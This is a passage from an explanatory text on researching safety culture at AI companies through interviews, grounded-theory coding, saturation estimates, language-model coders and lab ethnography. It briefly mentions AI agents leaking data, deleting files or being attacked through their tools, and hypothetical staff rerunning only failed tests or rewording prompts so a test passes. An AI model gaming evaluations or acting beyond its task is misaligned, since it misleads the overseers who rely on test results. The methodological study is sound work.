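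Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI described how far it had got in using AI to speed up its own research. Its chief scientist warned of the dangers at the same time and said he hoped for a slowdown. The work is going on despite his hope, so a worried engineer several levels below him probably can't bring about a slowdown. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) covers the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely fear it and that neither company acts responsibly. He is one person who had decided to leave, but he had seen both companies from the inside.

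One reply is that carrying on may be the responsible choice. If a careful company dropped out, a less careful one might take its place, and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research or influence the law. This could be true of some company, but employees of several competing companies seem to believe it about their own, and they can't all work for the most careful one. The belief is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep a well-paid and interesting job, so an interviewer should ask what evidence would change the person's mind.

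Another reply is that top researchers are hard to replace and can therefore push back. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that elite researchers are leading a rebellion that is reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the argument above underestimates their power. *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence of that power. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees took little risk by signing. It asks the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down later, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now.

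It's also possible that most employees aren't very worried. Many people see their work as just a job, and a company that grows quickly takes in newcomers who bring the habits of their last employer. In that case it is less puzzling that worried people build risky things, since they would be a minority. The interviews can't rule this out, because the employees who care least about AI risk are probably among the least likely to accept an interview about it.

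Worry can still do some good. In the earlier example, a worried engineer is more likely to notice 6 dangerous answers in 50 and to tell someone. What happens next depends on who has the authority to delay the launch and what the company rewards. Companies' published safety policies offer little reassurance about either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies of 12 companies, and eight got 10% or less on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for interviewing its engineering teams about early warning signs. The scores are based only on documents, and a company could have careful habits it never wrote down. But if worry had changed how these companies are run, more of them would probably have put some of those changes in writing.

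An interviewer can check directly whether worry affects conduct. She could ask a worried researcher for the last decision that the worry changed, such as a postponed training run, an added test or a dropped feature, and then confirm the answer with a colleague or in the records. The engineer described earlier put the chance of users getting dangerous instructions at 15%, while her team lead said 2%. The interviewer could ask her whether the lead knows her estimate, and how high the estimated risk would have to be for the team to delay the launch.

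## Interviews with product developers about daily decisions

Interviews with developers who build products on top of AI models can help show whether worry about a risk changes what people do, because these developers constantly have to decide what to fix this week. Most of the risks they handle, such as an agent leaking a customer's data, are far smaller than an intelligence explosion. Their choices still reveal what they put first when safety competes with other goals, although, as Texas City demonstrated, a company that pays attention to seat belts can still neglect the risk of an explosion.

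### Thirty-five developers at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All built AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over several steps, use other software as tools and act with limited supervision. Many of the agents did customer support or IT work.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They chose the three principles that concerned them most for their product from a list of eight that included fairness and accountability, then rated how relevant various risks under those three were. The researchers drew five of the relevant risks at random. In an interview of about an hour, the developer ranked these five by importance and explained the top and bottom choices.

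The developer then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that the team had tried to reduce. The risk goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls, which stop a cause from leading to the risk, go on the left, and protective controls, which limit the damage, go on the right. If the risk is that an agent deletes the wrong file, a vague instruction might be a cause and lost work a consequence. Making the agent ask before it deletes anything would be a preventive control, and a backup would be a protective one. The diagram is useful in interviews because a developer who says that the team takes a risk seriously then has to name its causes, consequences and controls.

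The risk developers raised most often was model inaccuracy (19 of 35), followed by actions that nobody could explain or trace (16), leaks of confidential information (14) and attacks through the agent's tools and data (10). The table shows their explanations for why some risks got attention and others didn't.

| Effect | What developers mentioned | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected a risk's priority | How well the agent does its task | 14 |
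| | Whether people would trust and use the product | 13 |
| | How bad a failure after launch would be | 12 |
| | Legal or financial penalties | 11 |
| | Clients' concerns and current business goals | 9 |
| Discouraged work on a risk | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| | A belief that the risk was someone else's responsibility | 15 |
| | A less capable agent | 12 |
| | Other business priorities | 10 |
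| | Lack of time | 9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that developers prioritized a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs. Otherwise, they often had more reasons to leave it alone than to fix it. One developer said, "I'm the tech guy," and thought that whatever he couldn't make reproducible was the organization's responsibility. The study's counts, like McLean's, are minimums.

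The abstract goes further and reports that developers put product and business risks ahead of wider harms such as job losses and loss of users' privacy, but the evidence for this is weaker. Developers could get job losses among their five risks only if they had chosen the principle on social and environmental wellbeing. Three had chosen it, and only one of them was given job losses to rank. The fact that only three chose it is some evidence of their priorities, but the questionnaire asked about concerns for the product. A developer could worry a great deal about jobs without seeing them as a problem with a customer-support tool.

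The appendix lists each developer's five risks, apparently in ranked order. Sixteen developers included a leak of confidential information, and 13 of them listed one first. These privacy rankings seem to conflict with the main finding, but the category combines personal data with trade secrets, so the developers may have been thinking of their clients rather than the public. One developer gave that reason, which fits the main finding.

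### Twenty-five developers and 23 rankings

The developers interviewed in 2024 for *We are not Future-ready* also ranked five privacy risks: poor management of training data, models that reveal what they have memorized, unintended use of people's prompts, attacks that extract information from a model, and misuse such as deepfakes. The 25 developers produced 23 different rankings. Three of the risks each came first seven times and last at least four times.

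There are 120 ways to order five risks, and 25 people choosing at random would produce about 23 different orders. So these developers agreed about as much as chance would predict, although 25 people are too few to rule out mild agreement. The wording of the question may partly explain this result. The researchers deliberately didn't specify whether they meant a risk to users, developers or the business, so two people with the same views could have given opposite rankings.

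It would be interesting to have everyone in a single company rank the same list of risks and interpret it the same way. If the company has a shared view of what is dangerous, the rankings should agree much more than they would by chance. Neither study could test this, because the European developers mostly worked for different employers and the IBM developers ranked different risks.

The European developers knew of many ways to protect privacy but reported using few beyond basic ones such as removing names and phone numbers. Several praised differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. Few could name a concrete case of anyone using the more advanced techniques. When the researchers asked who was ultimately responsible for privacy, nine named governments and eight named AI providers.

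### An old gap

Lee and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2020 that already described a "gap between principle and practice" in AI development. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier studies in which people building AI systems lacked time and faced conflicts with business goals when they tried to make those systems fairer. The team interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study fairness professionally. Even they found that writing proposals, securing funding and getting data left limited room for work on the social side of the problem.

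The gap has probably lasted, since different researchers keep finding it in different places. But we can't tell whether it has narrowed, because none of these researchers returned to the same company a few years later with the same questions. Lack of time is also a respectable excuse, which people would probably give even if the real reason was boredom, so its appearance in many studies is less informative than it seems.

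### Why developers might give flattering answers

Social desirability bias can shape a developer's answers even when she doesn't lie. If she likes her team, she may leave out the week it behaved badly. She may also fear that her employer will recognize her, which is reasonable when a published study lists each participant's job title and type of product. Professional pride makes it hard to admit that she shipped something she knew was weak. After enough training, she may also repeat the company's phrases before thinking about the question, much as the Norwegian railway managers gave high scores whenever they saw the word "safety".

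Small and Cook (2021), in *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, distinguish deception from what they call reasonableness bias, in which people give a sensible motive they didn't have at the time. In one of their examples, people who had run out of a house during an explosion said they wanted to escape before it blew up, though they couldn't have known that more explosions would follow. The IBM ranking exercise is open to this bias because developers had to explain why they ranked one risk above another, and people can easily come up with a good reason on the spot.

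Lee conducted all the interviews while at IBM Research, so developers were talking to someone at their own company. One explained a delay in reducing a risk by saying that the team had "prioritized other functionalities first". That may sound like common sense to a colleague, even though a safety campaigner would hear it as a confession. Some of the apparent candor about business priorities may therefore be another way of looking good. Another developer called his team's disclaimer "a crappy solution" and said, "It's just giving up." This is better evidence of candor, because few engineers would say that to impress anyone.

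Other parts of the IBM design could also have made the answers more favorable. An internal committee had to approve the study, and the need for approval may have led to milder questions even if the company never asked for them. The published interview guide has no question about whether a manager had ever overruled a developer or whether anyone was afraid to raise a risk. The bow-tie exercise covered only a risk that the team had tried to reduce, so developers never had to diagram one they had ignored. All three people who coded the transcripts worked for IBM and might have interpreted their colleagues' answers generously.

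The researchers took sensible precautions. They removed identifying details from the recordings, and the committee barred them from collecting names, ages or genders. The coders checked one another's work and discussed the themes with co-authors from outside IBM to guard against bias towards the firm. They also published the full interview guide, so readers can see what they didn't ask. Having outside coders work from the same transcripts would have been a stronger check, but a company may not want to release them.

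Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents, and they acknowledge that such people may be more aware of risk than most. This weakens any claim about how aware developers are in general, but it strengthens the finding that developers put the business first, because colleagues without experience of reducing risks probably do so at least as often.

In the European study, the researchers sent participants the full interview guide in advance, which they acknowledge may have increased social desirability bias. Google partly funded the work and employed three of the six authors. The developers had time to prepare good answers but still said they hardly used the advanced safeguards, which makes their admission more believable.

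### Whether talk is evidence of behavior

Some sociologists think interviews have a more basic problem than flattery. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) accuse many of their colleagues of the attitudinal fallacy, "the error of inferring situated behavior from verbal accounts". They start with an experiment from the 1930s, in which the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one place refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

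In a more recent experiment, by contrast, employers behaved worse than they said they would. Their survey answers implied a 61.7% chance that they would call back a black applicant with a criminal record, but when men who fitted that description applied for jobs, the employers called back 14.7% of the time. Because the hotel owners behaved better than they said they would, a researcher can't simply assume that everyone exaggerates their virtues and mark every answer down.

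Jerolmack and Khan think this happens because what people do depends heavily on the situation and on who else is there, and an interview is a different situation. They don't attribute it to lying, since an employer may sincerely believe he would hire a former prisoner and then react differently when one walks in. If so, building trust with interviewees won't help much, because they aren't hiding a truer answer. The researcher has to watch people act or limit her conclusions to what they say.

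Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that whether attitudes match behavior is too narrow a question. Interviews can reveal how people categorize the world, what they admire and what they imagine, which are all hard to observe. An observer can also miss important facts, such as whether someone has a family to fall back on. A researcher watching an AI team could similarly see an engineer stay silent in a meeting without knowing that her visa depends on her job. Lamont and Swidler accept that interviews have limits too, since people telling their story tend to make it more coherent than their life was.

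Other critics defended interviews as evidence of behavior. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, reviews the debate and cites an estimate that attitudes and later actions have an average correlation of 0.52, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. He considers that fairly high. At that level, attitudes account for about a quarter of the variation in what people do, which is useful for comparing large groups but not much help in predicting whether one engineer will object to a launch. Correlations also vary widely around the average. Jerolmack and Khan themselves point out that the correlation between people's stated voting intentions and their votes is as high as 0.85.

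Tavory adds that what people say can shape what happens later, because others plan around it. A manager who keeps telling his staff that anyone can stop a launch makes it more awkward to punish the first person who tries, even if he doesn't mean what he says.

For research on safety culture, the critics are most convincing about hypothetical questions such as "Would you refuse to release an unsafe model?", which closely resembles the question that employers got wrong about themselves. The critics are less convincing about accounts of particular past events, and Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help to reconstruct events that a researcher couldn't observe. In the IBM interviews, the rankings are closer to attitudes, while the bow-tie diagrams include controls that developers said their teams had put in place. Someone could check those controls by looking at the product.

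### Questions that leave less room for flattery

Several techniques can make flattering answers harder to give, though each has a weakness.

| Technique | Example for a developer | Why it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last concrete case | When did your team last discuss a leak of customer data? | The answer includes people and dates that others can confirm | The latest case may be unusual |
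| Ranking | Which of these five risks matters most, and which least? | Nobody can call everything a top priority | The order may have no effect on the work |
| Colleagues | How do other teams you know handle this? | Admitting a fault is easier when it is someone else's | Rivalry and guesswork |
| Documents | Could we look at your list of unfixed problems? | The team wrote it for another purpose | The company may refuse, or choose what to show |

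Asking about the last concrete case is the interview technique with the best evidence. Small and Cook describe research in which Americans reported their attendance at religious services more accurately when asked about the last time they went than when asked how often they go. People asked how often tended to describe the sort of person they thought they should be. Factory workers in the 1950s did the same when a researcher asked how often they went to union meetings. The IBM guide also used the last-case technique, with a question about the last time a developer's team had discussed a particular risk, but teams can discuss a risk for months without doing anything about it.

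A developer's ranking is much more useful when the interviewer can compare it with a document. Suppose a developer ranks leaks of customer data first, but the team's records show that it fixed eleven slow screens last quarter and no leaks. The interviewer can then ask why, and there may be a good reason, such as that the team had no leaks to fix. Small and Cook warn that outside evidence helps only if it concerns the same thing as the interview answer. A list of completed tasks shows what a team did, but not its reasons for doing it.

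Asking developers about their colleagues works partly because people draw on their own experience when they talk about others. This also makes the answers hard to count. If six developers each describe a careless team, they may be describing six different teams, the same team, or their own.

Minor changes in wording also help. Small and Cook recommend asking how something happened rather than why, since "why" tends to make people defend themselves. They also suggest asking what people would have done if one fact about a real case had been different. Cook did this in rural China, where parents said they valued sons and daughters equally. When she asked how their plans for more children would have changed if a particular son had been a daughter, their answers showed that the child's sex did matter to them. The question is still hypothetical, but tying it to a real decision makes it harder for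 people to give an idealized account of themselves.

### Rewriting a weak question

In the earlier example, a team lead told an interviewer that anyone at his company could stop a launch. She had probably asked something like, "Can anyone here stop a launch over safety?" This is a weak question because the right answer is obvious and takes one word, and "yes" may be true of the written policy even if nobody has ever used it. Hearing the word "safety" also reminds him of the company's phrases on the subject.

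She would do better to ask, "On a lot of teams, someone wants to hold a release back and it goes out anyway. When did that last come up on yours, and how did the team decide?" The first sentence makes this less embarrassing to admit, and the question is about one event and how it unfolded. The first sentence also suggests an answer, so she shouldn't keep pushing if the lead says it has never come up. She could instead ask him to go through the most recent release, starting with the first test result that anyone questioned.

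If he does describe a case, she can ask who raised the problem, what the team did that day and whether the release date moved. She could then ask to see that week's task list. If the lead says the team spent two days investigating, the list should show some sign of it.

She also wants to know whether he would have decided differently if a partner company hadn't tied an announcement to the date. She can't ask that directly, because she knows about the partner only from the engineer, and the lead might guess who told her. So she asks what would have delayed the release by a week. He might bring up the partner himself, or name a failure rate that would have been too high. Or he might look puzzled and say that the date was fixed.

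## Turning interviews into findings with grounded theory

An interviewer who has spoken to twenty people at an AI company has several hundred pages of transcripts. She needs a method for turning them into a claim about the company that someone else could check. Otherwise, she will probably build her account around the most vivid quotes. Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, is a widely used method.

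### From transcripts to an explanation

The work begins with open coding, in which the researcher reads a transcript line by line and gives each meaningful passage a short label, called a code. *Guide for Collecting and Analyzing Qualitative Data for Safety Culture Evaluations* (Miller, Hammond and Smith, 2016) gives a hypothetical example of workers complaining that managers talk down to them. The researcher could use the workers' own words, "treat us like children", as a code for every passage that expresses the same feeling. She could also start from a ready-made list, such as the nuclear industry's ten traits of a healthy safety culture. A list makes companies easier to compare, but nobody has established which traits matter most at an AI company, so codes taken from the transcripts are probably the better start. By the guide's estimate, coding takes 5 to 15 minutes a page, so 25 interviews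 of 25 pages each would take between 52 and 156 hours.

The researcher keeps comparing new passages with earlier ones as she codes, a procedure called constant comparison. She groups related codes into categories, then compares the categories too. Comparison can also lead her to split a code. When two people say "we ran out of time," one may mean that a test took too long and the other that nobody started it.

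She also writes memos, which are notes to herself about what a code seems to mean and what to ask next. If she dates them, she can later check whether she reached her conclusion before she had the evidence for it.

The memos guide theoretical sampling, which means choosing the next participant to test or develop the emerging idea. Coding therefore has to start early, and *Young adults’ needs when seeking first-line healthcare* began it after only three interviews. A good next participant is often someone whose experience might contradict the idea. If it does, the researcher treats it as a negative case and revises the explanation to cover it, or states where the explanation stops applying. At the end, she arranges the categories around a central one and explains how they are related. The result should explain something, such as when teams delay a release, and not just list what people talked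 about.

### Coding three statements about a delay

Suppose that a researcher asks three people on different teams about a release that their team might have delayed. The statements are invented.

| Interviewee | Statement | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | "I'd seen it leak a customer's address four times. They told me four isn't a pattern." | Counting cases; falling short of a pattern |
| Engineer | "You need a number to move a date. I only had a bad feeling, so I kept it to myself." | Needing a number; keeping a doubt quiet |
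| Product manager | "We'd have waited if anyone had shown us a problem. Nobody did." | Waiting only for proof; taking silence as good news |

The tester spoke up and the engineer didn't, but both thought their evidence fell short of what the company wanted. The manager would have accepted a delay only if somebody had proved there was a problem. The researcher puts all three statements in a category she calls "doubters must prove the danger". Comparing the engineer with the manager also gives her an idea for a memo, that the demand for numbers may keep people quiet and managers may then take the silence as reassurance. The engineer and the manager work on different teams, so she would need to interview an engineer and a manager from the same team to check this.

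If the category is right, teams will delay a release only when someone has strong evidence. To test this, the researcher looks for a team that delayed one. Its program manager tells her: "We held it for nine days. There weren't any numbers. Legal saw one screenshot and got nervous."

She codes this as "delaying without a number" and "legal getting nervous", and it doesn't fit her category. Following grounded theory, she changes the category to "the proof a team demands depends on who wants the delay", rather than calling the statement an exception and reporting that three out of four people described a demand for proof. The new category covers all four statements, since the tester needed a pattern to get a delay and the legal department needed one screenshot.

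Another explanation fits just as well. Teams may ask for less proof when a fault would embarrass the company, whoever reports it, because a screenshot can end up in a newspaper. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher needs to find an engineer who had an embarrassing screenshot, or a lawyer who was worried about something the public would never see. She should also check the release records, because so far she has only people's word that the nine-day delay happened.

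### Where the versions differ

Glaser and Strauss came to disagree about their method, as Makri and Neely (2021) note in *Grounded Theory*. Strauss wrote a more structured version with Juliet Corbin, a nursing researcher, and the sociologist Kathy Charmaz later developed a different version.

| Version | Stages of coding | Where the theory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Glaser | Open, selective, theoretical | It emerges from the data if the researcher doesn't force it |
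| Corbin and Strauss | Open, axial (relating categories to one another), selective | The researcher works it out by following set procedures |
| Charmaz | Initial, focused, theoretical | The researcher and the participants construct it together |

The stages overlap a good deal, and the versions differ mainly in what they expect the researcher to contribute. This matters at AI companies because few people would take on such a study without already having a view about AI risk. A researcher who fears a catastrophe might code the product manager's statement as "taking silence as good news", as above, while one who thinks such fears are overblown might code it as "acting on evidence", and both codes would fit the words. Glaser would want each researcher to set her view aside, while Charmaz would expect it to shape the theory and want her to examine how. Charmaz's position seems more realistic.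 A researcher could write down what she expects to find before the first interview, and ask a colleague with the opposite view to code some of the same transcripts.

Many studies use grounded theory's coding but not its other procedures. *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research* identifies constant comparison and theoretical sampling as the two main procedures of grounded theory, and theoretical sampling is the easier one to skip. Field and colleagues, for example, developed their codes from their 25 interviews about automated AI research, but they didn't choose each new participant to test an emerging theory. They never called their study grounded theory, and their approach is reasonable for describing opinions. But readers may mistake a theme for a tested explanation. A researcher who stopped after collecting the first three statements about delays would have reported that doubters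 must prove the danger, and would never have heard about the legal department.

### How many interviews are enough

Researchers usually justify ending their interviews by saying they reached saturation, meaning that new interviews were adding nothing. They could still have missed a practice that only some staff know about. If a share *p* of staff know about it, and each of them would mention it, the chance that *n* randomly chosen interviewees all fail to mention it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

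Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including seven current researchers at frontier companies. If 10% of staff know about a practice, such as rerunning only the bad test results, the chance of missing it is 7% with 25 random interviews and 48% with seven. The seven researchers may have come from as many as five companies. If the practice exists at only one company and two of the seven work there, the chance of missing it rises to 81%.

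The formula assumes that people who know about the practice will talk about it. If only half of them would, 25 interviews will miss it 28% of the time. A researcher may also want to hear about a practice from two people before believing it. Guest, Namey and Chen describe a tool by Fugard and Potts that calculates how many interviews this takes in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (2020). If 10% of people would mention a practice, a researcher needs 29 random interviews for an 80% chance of hearing about it at least twice.

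Samples built on referrals can do worse, because people tend to recommend colleagues who know the same things they do. Suppose 25 interviews come from five chains of five friends, and within each chain either everyone knows about the practice or nobody does. The 25 interviews are then no more likely to reveal the practice than five random ones, and the chance of missing it rises from 7% to 59%. Real chains are less uniform than this. Referrals can also beat random selection if the researcher asks each person who would know about a particular event, as in theoretical sampling.

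Guest and colleagues object to this use of probability because interviewers rarely sample at random and can't know in advance how common an undiscovered theme is. Both objections are right, but the arithmetic is still a useful warning of what a sample could miss, even under better conditions than most interviewers get.

As an alternative, Guest and colleagues propose a stopping rule that researchers can apply as they go. In their invented example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more, which is 19% of 37, so the researcher continues. Interviews 7 and 8 add only one, or 3%, which is below a threshold of 5%, so she stops. Guest and colleagues tested the rule by drawing 10,000 random resamples from each of three real sets of interviews. In the two more uniform sets, the rule typically signaled saturation after six interviews, which contained nearly 80%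 of the codes in the full set. In the third set, which covered women in Kenya and South Africa, the same version of the rule signaled saturation after nine interviews, which contained only 64% of the codes.

Other tests give similar numbers. Hennink and Kaiser (2022), in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, reviewed studies that tested saturation on real data and found that it usually came after 9 to 17 interviews. Most of those studies were about health and covered fairly similar people, such as patients with the same disease, whereas an AI company's engineers, lawyers and executives are less alike. Hennink and Kaiser also excluded saturation in the grounded theory sense, which requires the researcher to understand how the categories relate. For that, Wutich, Beresford and Bernard (2024), in *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis*, suggest 20 to 30 interviews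 or more, though they accept that nobody can fix the number in advance.

Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, examined five studies of patients and doctors with 30 to 70 interviews each. The researchers in those studies had used 90% of their codes after 15 to 23 interviews but were still applying new ones at or near the end. Many late codes applied to only one person. Squire and colleagues conclude that 90% may be enough. That is sensible for a study of how patients read drug warnings, but in a study of safety culture, a code that appears only once, in the last interview, could record something as serious as deleting a failed test.

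Saturation can also come too early when interviews are shallow. Wutich and colleagues warn that interviewers who ask few follow-up questions may soon stop hearing anything new and wrongly conclude that they have enough data. This is a serious danger at a company whose staff have learned the same phrases about safety. After nine people have said that anyone can stop a launch, the researcher may be hearing nothing new only because they all gave the official answer.

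### What agreement between coders shows

A researcher can check her coding by having a second person code the same transcripts. The percentage on which they agree is misleading, because two coders who seldom use a code will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each apply "keeping a doubt quiet" to 10% of passages. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% of passages, nearly always because neither applied the code. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. By convention, a kappa above about 0.6 counts as substantial agreement.

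Field and colleagues couldn't calculate agreement between coders for their main codes because the first author developed them alone, which they list as a limitation. A second coder from outside the circle of people who worry about AI risk would have helped most, because two coders who share a worldview or an employer can agree almost perfectly and make the same mistake.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found signs that coders who agree can be making the same mistake. Three trained people and five language models applied a list of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. An expert then compared pairs of codings without knowing who or what had produced them. On some codes the human coders agreed fairly well with one another, but the expert preferred the models' reading. For "entire lesson planning", she endorsed 56% of the disputed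 uses by models and 32% of those by people. She thought the people had all applied the code too narrowly. Another expert might have sided with the human coders, but the result is a good reason not to treat a high kappa as proof that a code is right.

### Language models as coders

Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to classify interviewees for their charts, for example by whether they expected companies to keep their best models internal. They gave Claude one anonymized transcript at a time and told it to extract supporting quotes and to choose "no clear position" where that applied. These are sensible precautions, and anyone with the transcripts could check the quotes. But Field and colleagues don't report comparing Claude's classifications with a person's, although 25 transcripts are few enough to classify by hand.

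Another weakness of their published example prompt is that it gave Claude each interviewee's type of organization. This label could have biased Claude's reading of unclear transcripts toward the study's finding that company researchers and academics see the path to automated research differently. The finding probably doesn't depend on the prompt, because the transcripts would often have revealed where someone worked anyway, and the finding also rests on what interviewees said about their workplaces. Still, Field and colleagues could have left the label out, or compared results with and without it. They could also have tried another company's model, since they interviewed staff at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

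Recent tests suggest that such checks are worthwhile. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, and compared its scores with those that two experts had agreed on. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.36 to 0.61. The lower values came from prompts that the researchers hadn't yet refined against a few human-scored transcripts. Even with the best prompts, the model matched the experts on all four themes in fewer than half of the interviews. Tang and colleagues also ran some prompts ten times and took the majority answer. This exposed unstable decisions, but it can't reveal errors that the model makes consistently.

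GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, when the expert had a preference between a person's coding and a model's, she chose the person's 51.5% of the time, which is no better than chance. The usual measure, overlap between coders, would have suggested that she'd probably prefer the humans, since the models overlapped with them much less than the humans did with one another. She preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of such comparisons and the older GPT-4o in 40%, so a researcher can't assume that a result for one model holds for another.

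Which codes a researcher gives to a model also matters. Liu and colleagues found that models did well on codes they could identify from the wording, such as grading. People did much better than models on 15 codes that depended on what a teacher was trying to do but hadn't said. Among disputed uses of the code for adapting a task to students at different levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the people's and 27% of the models'. Many codes that matter for safety culture also depend on what people leave unsaid. A model could easily find every mention of a launch date but might miss that a manager has taken silence as good news.

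Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. The five models in that study generally agreed with one another more than with the human coders, and when all five chose a code, the human coders had chosen it only 63% of the time. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had AI coders debate the passages they coded differently. Accuracy was higher when the debates were intense and stayed unresolved, so quick agreement between two models isn't good evidence that their coding is accurate.

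Automating all of grounded theory is harder than automating the coding. According to *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026), existing automated systems rarely keep all the stages of the method and tend to stop after a fixed number of rounds without testing for saturation. A system that works from a finished set of transcripts also can't interview the team that delayed its release. And researchers who hand over the first reading lose the chance to get to know their material through open coding, as participants warned in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025).

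A researcher can more safely use a model to look for negative cases after she has coded a good share of the transcripts herself. She could give it 200 interviews and ask for every passage in which a team delayed a release without strong evidence. She would read each passage in context, so a wrong suggestion would waste only a few minutes of her time. The model might still miss some cases, so she should also read a random selection of the interviews in which it found nothing.

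## Direct observation of AI developers

Even careful coding of interviews can't recover what developers left out. Dittrich, Sharp and de Souza (2024) point out in *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* that developers may not think an everyday habit is worth mentioning, or may keep quiet about one that others would disapprove of. They also advise observers to ask why a habit that looks bad makes sense to the people who have it. One software team they describe kept no documents on the overall design of its product and didn't want any. Another project, which did keep such documents, suggested a possible reason. Once people could look up the design, architects and developers might stop discussing it, and the architects could lose track of how it was changing.

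A few researchers have watched people build AI systems. They worked in universities and at one nonprofit foundation, mostly on projects where a mistake would make the product poor rather than dangerous. They therefore learned more about how developers judge quality than how they judge danger.

### Computer vision laboratories

The longest of these studies is *Pixels and Weights*, by the sociologist Engdahl (2025). Over four years, he conducted 36 interviews with people who work on computer vision, AI that interprets or generates images and video. He also spent a month observing an American university laboratory and 14 months following a group of universities and a large technology company as they built a benchmark, a shared test for comparing models.

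People at the American laboratory couldn't read a model's reasoning from the numbers inside it, so they judged it by graphs, scores and the images it produced. One said that experiments helped them "understand the behavior of the black box, but not necessarily why it works". They wanted to understand a model well enough to decide what to try next. In one meeting, the group watched an animated body move in an S shape, and someone asked whether the model had copied the movement from its training data or generated it independently. The presenter had written the movement in by hand and hadn't checked whether the training data contained it. Without that question, colleagues could have credited the model with an ability it didn't have. The same confusion could affect a safety test, and few people would think to mention it in an interview a month later.

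The researchers also had their own words for quality, calling a clever fix a "trick" and a shaky one a "hack", but two people could use different words for the same fix. One participant explained that people call an idea a hack to disparage it and a trick to stay neutral. An observer at an AI company could note what people call a failed test, and whether the word changes as the launch gets closer.

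In another meeting, the group argued over whether to add a new tool to a model that reconstructs body movements. Some thought the tool needed more testing, while others wanted to see what it could do. They put it off and used methods they trusted to give results by the deadline. The deadline made them more cautious because the untested tool was optional. A deadline probably makes developers less cautious when the untested part is the product itself.

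Engdahl writes much less about harm. One laboratory he studied was adapting models for radiation therapy, where errors could injure patients, but he focused on how researchers get a borrowed model to work in a new place. He found that they rely on their expertise, reputation and contacts to keep going when something unexpected happens. Researchers studying safety culture would also need to ask whether a good reputation lets people keep going when they should stop. Engdahl also visited companies and found the visits very informative, but he regrets that they barely feature in his published articles.

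### A nonprofit laboratory in Belgrade

For *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu studied an AI laboratory in Belgrade from October to December 2023. The laboratory, which belonged to a foundation that supports diplomats from small and developing countries, was building a system to transcribe and summarize international conferences and answer questions about them. Wu visited twice, joined online meetings and had access to some of the code.

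The laboratory's manager worried that the chatbot would present a politician's personal opinion as a country's official position. Its search tool processed each passage in isolation, so it couldn't determine whether the speaker had been in office at the time. This could have misled users about a government's policy, but the manager called it a performance problem, never an ethical one. Staff described most of the problems they raised in meetings the same way. An interviewer might therefore have learned much more by asking the manager what was wrong with the chatbot than by asking him about ethics.

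Wu also saw how the laboratory decided what makes a good summary. It consulted a linguist, a debater and an experienced conference reporter. The reporter wanted to know only what was new that year, because she had covered the same event many times. Someone attending for the first time would probably have wanted something else. A team could set the pass mark for a safety test in the same way, relying on whoever it happened to ask.

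Wu proposes that a social scientist or ethicist inside the laboratory keep an "ethnographic audit trail", a dated record of what developers decided, which alternatives they considered and who influenced them. Software already records changes to code, but usually not the circumstances behind them. In the earlier example of a bad test result before a launch, the software would record that somebody reworded the prompts. The observer's entry from that day might add that the lead had asked whether the test was faulty. An auditor could later compare that entry with the signed checklist.

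Wu had not tested the method when he proposed it, and he admits that no observer could record the background to every small change. The observer would have to choose which changes to record, and Wu's theory offers little help, because he argues that every technical decision is also an ethical one. He also hopes that she would encourage developers to think more about ethics. That might do some good, but it would make her record less reliable by changing the habits she was there to document. Wu had this problem himself, because he wrote instructions for the summarizing model based on the few conferences he had attended, so he was partly studying his own work.

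### A chatbot for university teachers

The best evidence of how checks weaken under pressure comes from *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026). For 12 weeks in 2025, Szymanski worked at a private American university on a three-person team building a chatbot to advise faculty on teaching. She could read the team's messages, emails and shared documents.

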